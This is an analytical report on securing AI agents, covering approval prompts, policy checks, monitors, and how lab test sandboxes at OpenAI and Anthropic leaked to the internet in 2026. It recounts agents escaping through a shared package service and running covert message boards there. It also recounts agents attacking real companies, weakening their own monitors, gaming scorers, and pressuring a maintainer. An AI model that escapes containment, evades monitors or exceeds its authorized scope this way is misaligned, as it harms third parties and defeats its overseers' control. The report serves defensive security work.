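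Many approval prompts have the weakness of relying on the agent's own description of what it is about to do. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) proposes that a separate program produce the description from the action itself, through a channel the agent cannot write to. The program then ties the user's approval to a hash of that action and refuses to run anything else under that approval.

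Weng's prototype translates commands into plain warnings, such as a notice that a command runs code from the internet. If it can't work out what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable. Weng tested it on two public collections of commands that other people had compiled:

| Collection | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to misuse common programs | 1,330 | 10.0% passed with no warning |
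| Examples of ordinary use | 28,798 | 87.0% marked as uninspectable |

Both results come mainly from the prototype's list of trusted programs. A longer list would reduce the warnings about ordinary commands but let more misuse through. The prototype also relies on a sandbox to stop the agent from acting without it. The design is sound, but the prototype would ask the user about 95.9% of the ordinary commands, including some that it analyzed successfully and classified as risky. People would quickly learn to click through that many prompts.

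### Approval by habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's tests with dangerous commands are stronger evidence. Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), so human approval was a weak safeguard in these tests. The model behind auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and Weng cites an independent evaluation in which auto mode missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the user's request were unclear.

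Similarly, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved it more often over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. They might have correctly learned that the code was usually good. The paper argues that habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, but its evidence doesn't fully rule out the other explanation.

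Prompts are also hard to answer well. Of the 290 reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. The effect of a refusal can be just as unclear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

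The main fix is to ask users for approval less often, and about things they can judge. Hyrax notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. A sandbox can allow harmless actions without a prompt, and fixed rules can block forbidden ones. The remaining prompts should show the effect of the action and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, whether the user could undo it. Individual actions still need checks after a user approves a plan, because the agent may depart from it.

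### Checking calls against fixed rules

The Open Agent Passport specifies checks that need neither a person nor a model. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits. When the model requests a tool call, the harness pauses it and sends it to a policy program. The program checks, in order, that the passport is active, that it includes this kind of action, that a policy exists for the action, and that the amount, recipient and other details are within the limits. It blocks the call at the first failed check and signs a record of the decision. The same request under the same rules always gets the same result.

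Uchibeke, whose company APort develops the system, tested it in a public contest where people tried to talk a banking agent into sending them money. In a follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of the contest's attacks on 14 models, with and without the check.

| Test | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%) under a permissive policy | 0 of 879 succeeded under a policy that allowed no payments |
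| Replay | 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs with the model alone | 0 in 69,297 runs with the check |

The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone and the strict one allowed none, so any working check would have produced 0% under the strict policy. The fall from 74.6% to 0% therefore does not show that the check can tell good payments from bad ones. Participants also chose which level to attack, so the two groups may have differed.

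The replay is a much better test. Both conditions used the same policies, which allowed payments to some recipients and not others. The check blocked every transfer to a forbidden recipient but let 25,370 other payments through, so the agent could still work. The models rarely made forbidden transfers on their own, in about 0.2% of runs, so the check is most valuable against the rare attack that works. Half of these cases came from two of the 790 contest sessions.

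These results depend on the harness sending every call to the policy program. The specification assumes this but cannot enforce it. The results also cover only payments in a simulated bank. A payment to an approved recipient can still be a mistake. Because the first version judges each call separately, a series of small payments could also exceed a sensible total. Uchibeke plans to add rules that track totals over time. The check takes about 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, plus the time to reach them, which is short compared with a typical model call.

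### Checking where the arguments came from

Fixed rules cannot distinguish between two identical calls made for different reasons. An email to a colleague may be what the user asked for, or the result of an injected instruction. Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use the history of each call to tell them apart. Their system records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and then applies up to three checks:

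1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments with earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
2. For calls that remain uncertain, a program checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a source it can verify.
3. A language model judges whatever is left by comparing the call with the user's request.

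In the paper's headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of benign runs, but the researchers tested the rules on the same runs they had derived them from. They also report fairer tests of the same rule-based version.

| Runs used to derive the rules | Injections blocked | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The same runs as in the test | 94.3% | 95.1% |
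| Other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Runs from a different benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |

When the system meets unfamiliar work, protection hardly changes, but the share of tasks wrongly blocked rises from about one in 20 to one in five. A company could expect results nearer the middle row if it has plenty of records from its own agent and the agent's tasks are fairly repetitive. On the same benchmarks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of injections but allowed only 31.0% of benign runs, so Agent-Sentry is somewhat less secure but much more useful.

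Agent-Sentry's weakest assumption is that the model driving the agent correctly reports where each argument came from. An injected instruction could also cause the model to misreport these sources. Agent-Sentry checks many of the reports against the actual text of the sources, which helps, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the reports. CaMeL's interpreter tracks sources itself, so it does not need the model's reports.

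The last check, like every language-model monitor, reads untrusted text, so an attacker can write text aimed at the monitor as well as the agent. Sequeira and colleagues mark such text as data, but their monitor could still accept a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number. Results also depend heavily on the monitor's prompt. Used alone in their larger benchmark, the monitor blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of benign runs with a carefully tuned prompt, compared with 75.5% and 82.0% with a basic one.

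Auto mode reduces this exposure by withholding tool results from its monitor, but a tool call's arguments can contain an attacker's words too. A system should therefore let a language model refuse actions that the fixed rules allow, but never approve actions that the rules forbid.

### Attaching the monitor

A good monitor can still fail if the system around it lets the action change after the check. A sound design handles each tool call as follows:

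1. The harness parses the model's request once and saves a copy that the agent cannot change. The copy includes the tool's version, all the arguments, the working folder and any settings that affect the result.
2. The harness replaces names with fixed objects where it can. It opens files and keeps the handles, and it saves the contents of any script the call will run.
3. The monitor and, if necessary, the user judge this copy. A trusted program writes the user's prompt from it.
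4. The harness attaches the approval to a hash of the copy, for one use and a limited time.
5. The harness executes the saved copy and does not ask the model for the request again. If the action depends on something outside the copy, such as a price, the service checks that condition as it acts.

The second step matters because a command can stay the same while the script it runs changes. If the agent edits a test script after the user approves it, a hash of the command alone would still match.

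The harness or host should send its record of each action, as it is made, to storage where the agent can't edit or delete anything. Pirch and colleagues managed to alter log files that lacked this protection. In the Open Agent Passport, each signed record also contains a hash of the one before it, so a later edit or a missing entry breaks the chain. Comparing the harness's records with those from the host or network edge can reveal actions that were never added to the chain, such as a file change that no tool call explains.

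The monitor's program, rules and signing keys must also be out of the agent's reach, preferably on another machine or at least under another user account. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to check them. An agent may do this without hostile intent, for example because a monitor is blocking its task and the agent has permission to edit the monitor's configuration. A person should have to approve changes to the monitor through a route the agent cannot use.

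Finally, the system should block actions when the monitor crashes, takes too long or cannot interpret a request. In the APort contest, 173 refusals were for malformed or incomplete requests, which a more lenient program might have let through. Sending an alert and continuing is a poor substitute, because people can miss alerts, as happened in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. But blocking means that a broken monitor stops the agent's work, so operators will be tempted to switch it off. The Open Agent Passport lets operators allow calls during a failure while they are developing or migrating a system, but it records that choice. For an agent that can spend money or delete data, a second copy of the monitor is a better way to handle outages.

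## How did isolated test environments reach the internet in 2026?

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can attack computer systems. They usually turn off the safeguards that would block such attacks, so they rely on the test environment to contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in such tests had reached the internet and broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use, whereas Anthropic's had an open internet connection from the start.

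### A shared package service at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled network access separately. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave many of them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a third-party program that can fetch and store software packages. Agents could then install packages without contacting public sites themselves. But Artifactory could contact the internet, and agents in different sandboxes could read the data it stored. Many of the sandboxes also used the same Artifactory credential.

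| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent that could not download the files for its task tried to reach them through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file there |
| May 12–13 | Another agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began using Artifactory as a message board |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed around the same time |
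| June 26 | Agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
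| July 7–8 | Security evaluations resumed, and agents reached the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym, connect its agents to the breach and disclose the incident |

Staff investigated the June 27 alert and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until Artifactory failed. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

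The July repairs closed the flaws that OpenAI knew about, but the sandboxes could still reach a service with internet access. Less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents found another way out. They also started a new message board, this time with messages in folder names.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

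METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board, but those that did could build on each other's work. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds more joined in.

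Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among them. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the account of how the boundary failed comes largely from OpenAI. OpenAI has not always disclosed such incidents promptly. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters made it public.

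### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, which together involved six runs.

In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside company, Irregular, connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection until the review.

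- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
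- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The count has since risen to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, including one from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. These numbers do not show how often models misuse an open connection, because Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs had internet access.

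In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried and failed eight times to end the task, then looked for other ways to complete it. A harness should let an agent stop and report that a task is broken.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the prompt had misinformed the models. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

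An accurate prompt might therefore not have been enough. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is surely right, because a model needs access to a registry to publish a package there.

Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation of the incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. METR's November report on Anthropic covered using AI to speed up AI development, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation.

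The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

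### Transitive reach

Trying to open a website from inside Anthropic's test environment would have revealed the problem, but the same test at OpenAI would have shown nothing wrong because OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections. On July 9, these controls blocked a direct connection attempt by an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

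```
A (sandbox)          may not reach   C (internet)
A (sandbox)          may reach       B (package service)
B (package service)  may reach       C (internet)

With a flaw in B:    A  →  B  →  C
```

If A may reach B and B may reach C, a flaw in B can let A reach C. The attacker may only need to influence which address B contacts, without fully controlling B. B is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The network controls allow the request because it comes from B, which has permission to use the internet.

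A shared service can also connect two sandboxes that cannot contact each other:

```
A1 (one sandbox)  →  writes to B  →  A2 (another sandbox) reads from B
```

This path does not even require a flaw. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with the credential they had received for installing packages.

An operator can find everything a sandbox could possibly reach by listing what it may contact, then what those services may contact, and so on until the list stops growing. For example, a sandbox might be allowed to contact only a package service and a build server. If the build server can publish software, a flaw in it could let the sandbox publish software too. The list overstates what an agent can normally do, since most services refuse most requests, but it shows which programs the boundary depends on. Lampson's transitivity rule calls for the same analysis.

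GitLab (2026) points out that this structure is common outside AI laboratories. Automated build systems, hosted sandboxes and tool servers often run code that is allowed to contact only the services on an approved list. People mostly wrote these lists to stop data from leaving, but each listed service also extends what the code might reach.

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's documentation that permission to connect covers a whole destination, not just the operation the operator expects. OpenAI had a similar problem in May. Some agents had access to a web cache, a centrally controlled service that gave them internet content. They used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with credentials they had found online, and then to set up a small program there that relayed their requests to other sites. OpenAI has found no evidence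 that this contributed to the July breach.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Both laboratories have since added more layers.

| Repair | Laboratory | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines or other stronger sandboxes | Both | Assume the code may attack its host |
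| Restrict network traffic at the sandbox and again in the surrounding cluster | OpenAI | One mistake should not open a way out |
| Isolate, restrict or replace services that sandboxes can reach | OpenAI | A permitted service is part of the boundary |
| Allow only a connection to the model's own API by default | Anthropic | Deny everything the test does not need |
| Check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation | Anthropic | A configuration may not do what its owner thinks |
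| Stop suspicious runs automatically or within a short time | Both | Limit the damage when prevention fails |

Stronger sandboxes alone would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's containers already ran inside virtual machines, and agents reached the internet through Artifactory the day before any of them took over a virtual machine. Stronger sandboxes still matter because an agent that takes over its virtual machine may find other credentials and network connections there.

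The refused connection on July 9 shows why network controls should be outside anything the agent can take over. Two layers of control are safer than one, but both can fail together if they make an exception for the same vulnerable service. OpenAI's new rules address this by barring high-risk workloads from all internet access, direct or transitive, except through a cached service for specific tasks. But OpenAI may allow other workloads to fetch live pages through that service. If both groups share one copy, a flaw in it could let a high-risk agent use the live connection, as happened with Artifactory. Running separate copies, with no outgoing connection from the high-risk one, would avoid this.

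OpenAI removed the shared credential but has not said that each run will get its own. Separate credentials would be a sensible next step, because a service could then keep each run's files apart and record which run made each request, and staff could cut off one run without interrupting the rest. But they help only if the service enforces the separation. METR reports that agents could write to the second message board with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that Artifactory does not seem designed to hide users' activity from one another.

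A shared service can also keep data after a sandbox is gone. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Cleaning up after an intrusion therefore includes closing the intruders' accounts, replacing the service's signing keys and deleting whatever the intruders stored.

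The new shutdown rules most directly address the decision of June 27. If OpenAI's safety and security teams receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should now pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a given evaluation at once, and to end a run if nobody answers an alert. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

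Anthropic's new monitor checks each action before it runs. If it detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was a simulation. A fixed rule that ends a run whenever traffic reaches a public address would not be affected by the models' reasoning.

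Anthropic also wants its partners to give models less reason to look for a way out, by confirming that each task has a solution and by stating limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which might be false. These measures take little effort and are probably useful, but like any prompt, they can only influence what the model does.

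### Keeping secrets out and checking requests

OpenAI put its shared Artifactory credential where agents could use it directly, which is how they were able to turn it into administrator access. With secret injection, the credential stays outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds it to approved requests. For a package download, this could work as follows:

1. The agent sends the proxy a request that contains no credential.
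2. The proxy identifies the run from its network connection, which the agent cannot change.
3. The proxy checks the destination and the operation against the rules for that run.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy adds the credential and forwards it.
5. The proxy removes any credential from the reply before returning it.

The last step matters because some services include parts of a request in their replies. OpenAI's agents captured some credentials this way. The proxy should also tie each credential to one destination, so an agent cannot have it sent elsewhere.

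Anthropic now asks external evaluators to keep its model API keys outside the test environment. The *aiAuthZ* gateway described earlier applies the same idea to an agent's other services. Secrets stored outside the sandbox also need protection. On July 19, agents used credentials from a compromised OpenAI machine to read 956 secrets from a central store, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. A machine's credentials should give access only to the secrets it needs for its job.

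Secret injection prevents an agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still misuse the credential by sending requests through the proxy. The proxy's egress rules, which govern traffic leaving the sandbox, therefore need to cover what each request does as well as where it goes. ceLLMate, the research system that checks browser agents' web requests, takes this approach.

For a package service, such rules could allow downloads of approved packages and refuse everything else. They would have blocked the first message board, where agents uploaded files, and the second, where they created folders. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it restricted the types of requests that agents could send, but the remaining types still let agents make a message board and get out of the isolated environment. OpenAI had also blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable, but a denylist like this doesn't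 block vulnerable paths that aren't on it.

Even a strict list of approved requests has limits, because someone has to work out what every request does, and a flaw in the service can make a harmless-looking one do something else. Downloads can also carry information. METR found that agents could notice which packages others were fetching even before they began leaving messages. An agent could therefore, in principle, signal to others through its choice of packages, which would be a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

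For many tests, removing the live package service is simpler. The operator can install the necessary packages before the run or give each sandbox its own read-only copy of a package collection. The agent then has no shared storage to write to and no service that could relay its requests to the internet. This approach requires more storage and preparation, and some tasks will fail because a package is missing. Those drawbacks are reasonable when the test asks the model to break into computers.

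The model's own API may then be the only connection left, and an agent can learn more through it than the operator expects. AISI placed an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal proxies for language models. The agent could still identify the institute, give the full name of the person running the test, and describe part of the institute's cloud systems. Some of this information came from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. Operators can replace those domain names with neutral ones.

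## How can anyone tell whether a boundary holds?

AISI checked its sandbox by putting an agent inside it. Anthropic found its open connection only after models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI noticed earlier escapes, but its repairs did not stop agents from escaping again and breaking into Hugging Face. Developers have four main ways to check a boundary before relying on it.

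| Check | What a good result means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration test | This sandbox refused the forbidden actions that someone tried | Routes that nobody tried |
| Fuzzing | Altered inputs caused no failure that the fuzzer could detect | Inputs it did not generate, and failures that look like normal behavior |
| Adversarial benchmark | These attackers failed within their budget | Better attackers, longer attempts, and flaws outside the benchmark |
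| Formal proof | No run of the system can break the stated property, if the assumptions hold | False assumptions, and harm that the property does not rule out |

### Trying the forbidden action

A configuration test runs a program in the sandbox that attempts things the sandbox should block, such as opening a public website or reading a file on the host. The program needs the same network, folders and credentials as the agent, because a sandbox set up specially for testing may have different settings. It should also attempt something the rules allow. If that fails too, the program may be broken, so its failure to reach the internet doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it.

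Such a test takes seconds, so a harness can repeat it before every run. It would have revealed Anthropic's open connection in 2026 but not the flaw in OpenAI's package service. Rashidi describes SandboxEval, a broader set of tests for a framework used in AI safety evaluations. The tests check for leaked data, unauthorized file changes and unwanted network access while untrusted code runs.

Passing these tests confirms that the sandbox enforces its rules, but the rules may still be the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes default settings that block the network and let commands write in the project folder, except to Git's and Codex's own settings. A tester could quickly confirm that these defaults work, but they still allow harm. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a code-formatting package installed in the project, and the developer's editor later runs it outside the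 sandbox. The defaults also let commands read most of the files the user can read, because compilers and other tools need many of them. A test might therefore read an API key elsewhere on the machine without breaking any rule.

### Searching for unknown flaws

Fuzzing can find mistakes that nobody thought to test for. ConfFuzz found hundreds of flaws in the interfaces between program components, and ShellSieve used a related method to find gaps in command denylists. Each finding comes with an input that reproduces it, so maintainers can confirm the flaw and check that a fix works.

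A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The fuzzer needs an automatic way to recognize a failure, and a crash is far easier to recognize than a tool that returns another customer's file without an error. For the `read_file` tool described earlier, a developer could put a marked file outside the project, generate thousands of paths and folder changes, and check that the marked text never comes back. The result would be meaningful only for that rule. Anyone reporting it should also state which functions the fuzzer reached and how long it ran.

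### Letting models attack

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 scenarios across three layers of container software. In the first results, from March 2026, leading models often escaped through known misconfigurations but never succeeded at the two highest difficulty levels, which included the harder kernel cases.

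Those results were out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that the public benchmark can no longer measure progress. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the first tests, so longer attempts may explain part of the improvement.

In the first tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in budget added a similar number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. A claim that no model escaped therefore means little without the budget and the number of attempts. Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, and five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. Even if an agent escapes in only one run out of 1,000, an operator should expect about ten escapes in 10,000 runs.

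SandboxEscapeBench uses only known flaws in containers and leaves out attacks on hypervisors. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times but did not escape from Firecracker. Three is a slightly generous count, because the first attempt crashed the host before the model could read the target file. The model also ran outside the virtual machine and worked in it remotely, so it may have learned details of the host that a confined agent would have to guess.

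Updating the software did not solve the problem, since the model found unreported flaws in the newest versions. Results from one tester on one computer cannot show how often models escape, but a single escape shows that a boundary can fail. The model did not escape Firecracker, but this is weaker evidence that a boundary holds. The model still crashed the host, and Trail of Bits, a security company, thinks it might have escaped with more time.

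Contests bring in attackers whom the defenders did not choose. Rashidi describes the coding-agent category of the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking competition, where contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. An attack counted only if it crossed a security boundary during ordinary use, with the agent's permission controls switched on. Several entries against Claude Code and Codex repeated flaws that the vendors already knew about. These repeats are weak evidence that few easy flaws remain to be found, but they also mean that attackers can find the same flaws before a fix reaches users.

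### What the seL4 proof covers

A formal proof can rule out flaws that tests would miss. The best-known example for an operating system is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel provides only a few basic functions and leaves file systems and most drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code meets a precise specification, with a computer checking every step. The proof excludes classes of error such as buffer overflows.

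The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, later removed that assumption by extending the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof covers the binary code only for some processor architectures. The project also proved that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality, which correspond to Saltzer and Schroeder's three kinds of violation.

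The confidentiality proof divides the system into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which. Let s and t be two possible states of the machine, and s' and t' the same states one step later. Let d be the partition that is running and p any partition. The condition is roughly this:

```
If     p cannot tell s from t,
and    the scheduler cannot tell s from t,
and    d cannot tell s from t (needed only if the policy lets d send to p),
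then   p cannot tell s' from t'.
```

If the policy does not let d send to p, a secret held by d cannot affect what p observes after a step. Proving this for single steps is enough, because a longer run is a series of them.

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that this part alone took 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months for 8,830 lines of C. KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, has more than 13 times as much code. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists a proof of confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM, but a proof about a model does not rule out mistakes in the real code unless another proof shows that the code matches the model. Some of the flaws that GPT 5.6-Cyber found were in KVM itself.

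According to *HYDRA* (2017), the seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware, assembly code, boot code and cache management are correct, that there are no timing side channels, and that direct memory access is either off or trusted. Direct memory access lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. Graphics processors and fast network cards depend on it, so an operator who runs AI models on the same machine would have to examine this assumption closely. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) adds that the proof assumes memory operations happen one at a time and in order, which is not always true of modern multicore processors.

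Timing is the most important exclusion for confidentiality. One partition may still learn about another from small delays, as in Lampson's example of a program that varies its load. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work toward closing this gap. It also explains that the existing proof depends on a scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slices in rotation. The proof would not cover a provider that lets busy sandboxes use the time of idle ones, which is much cheaper.

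The seL4 project argues that a short, explicit list of assumptions is an advantage because people can concentrate their checking on it. This is a good argument, since boot code and a list of devices are much easier to review than a whole kernel. But the operator still has to review them for the actual machine.

Even if every assumption holds, the proof doesn't show that the policy is safe. If an operator mistakenly lets a sandbox send data to the internet, seL4 will allow it. Shared services can also undermine isolation. Suppose OpenAI had put each sandbox and its package service, Artifactory, in separate partitions on seL4, with a policy that let the sandboxes contact Artifactory and Artifactory contact the internet. The agents could have exploited the same flaw in Artifactory and escaped without violating anything the proof guarantees. They could also have left each other messages in Artifactory,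 because the policy let them all use it.

A team could prove properties of the shared service too, if it were small enough. *Formalization of security* cites Quark, a web browser for which researchers used "shim verification". They proved that a small program between the browser's untrusted parts and the rest of the system behaves correctly, but did not verify the untrusted parts. A proxy that only allows downloads of approved packages would be a reasonable candidate for this method, unlike a general-purpose package server with many features.

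### What researchers have not compared

Developers have little research to help them choose between defenses. Rashidi's survey sorts 39 papers on the security of agents' execution, published from 2023 to 2026, into 17 categories. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. A developer can't look up whether a stronger sandbox or expiring permissions would stop more attacks, or how much adding one to the other would help.

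Rashidi's survey of eleven papers supports the claim that such comparisons are rare, but it is too small to show that nobody has made one. Even if the papers were a random sample, finding no comparison among them would be compatible with up to 24% of all such papers containing one. The sample was not random, because Rashidi found the papers through search terms and citations, and acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive. The documented check of each paper also used its abstract page, and a comparison might appear only in the body.

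Rashidi also overstates the problem by concluding that every isolation and access-control paper tested its defense against attacks its authors had built. Two of the six access-control papers in the survey are exceptions. One describes the Open Agent Passport, which members of the public tried to defeat in a contest, and the other mainly argues for a new approach. The concern is still reasonable, because researchers who design both the defense and the attack can overlook the same weakness in both.

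The enforcement mechanisms in the survey all rely on a correctly written policy, but Rashidi suspects that mistakes in policies cause at least as much risk as failures to enforce them. Chen and Lin's denylist study, from the survey, makes this plausible because it found gaps in most of the lists developers had written. No study in the survey measured similar mistakes for newer systems such as capabilities. As an easy first step, Rashidi recommends testing those systems with the commands that the denylists missed.

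Some harmful actions break no policy. Rashidi cites a benchmark that used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs to measure how often agents did more than the user had asked. When the researchers removed from the prompt a sentence stating the authorized scope, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents had permission for the extra actions, so a test of the sandbox would have found nothing wrong.

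CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, makes a similar distinction between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent had permissions that limited which service it could call but not which customers' reservations it could act on. A test of authorization would have to call the permitted service and try to act on another customer's reservation.

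### Scoring a sandbox

Product descriptions rarely make clear how strong a sandbox is. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a proposed standard, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026. It scores the strength of seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging.

| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
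| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The limit works only if the program cooperates |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit from outside the program's control, but an operator can change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can lift it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

A second score, from 0 to 3, covers how finely an operator can set the limits. The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats. For example, it counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. Developers can combine products and take the best score for each layer. The project has scored 26 products and provides a program that checks the claims in a running sandbox.

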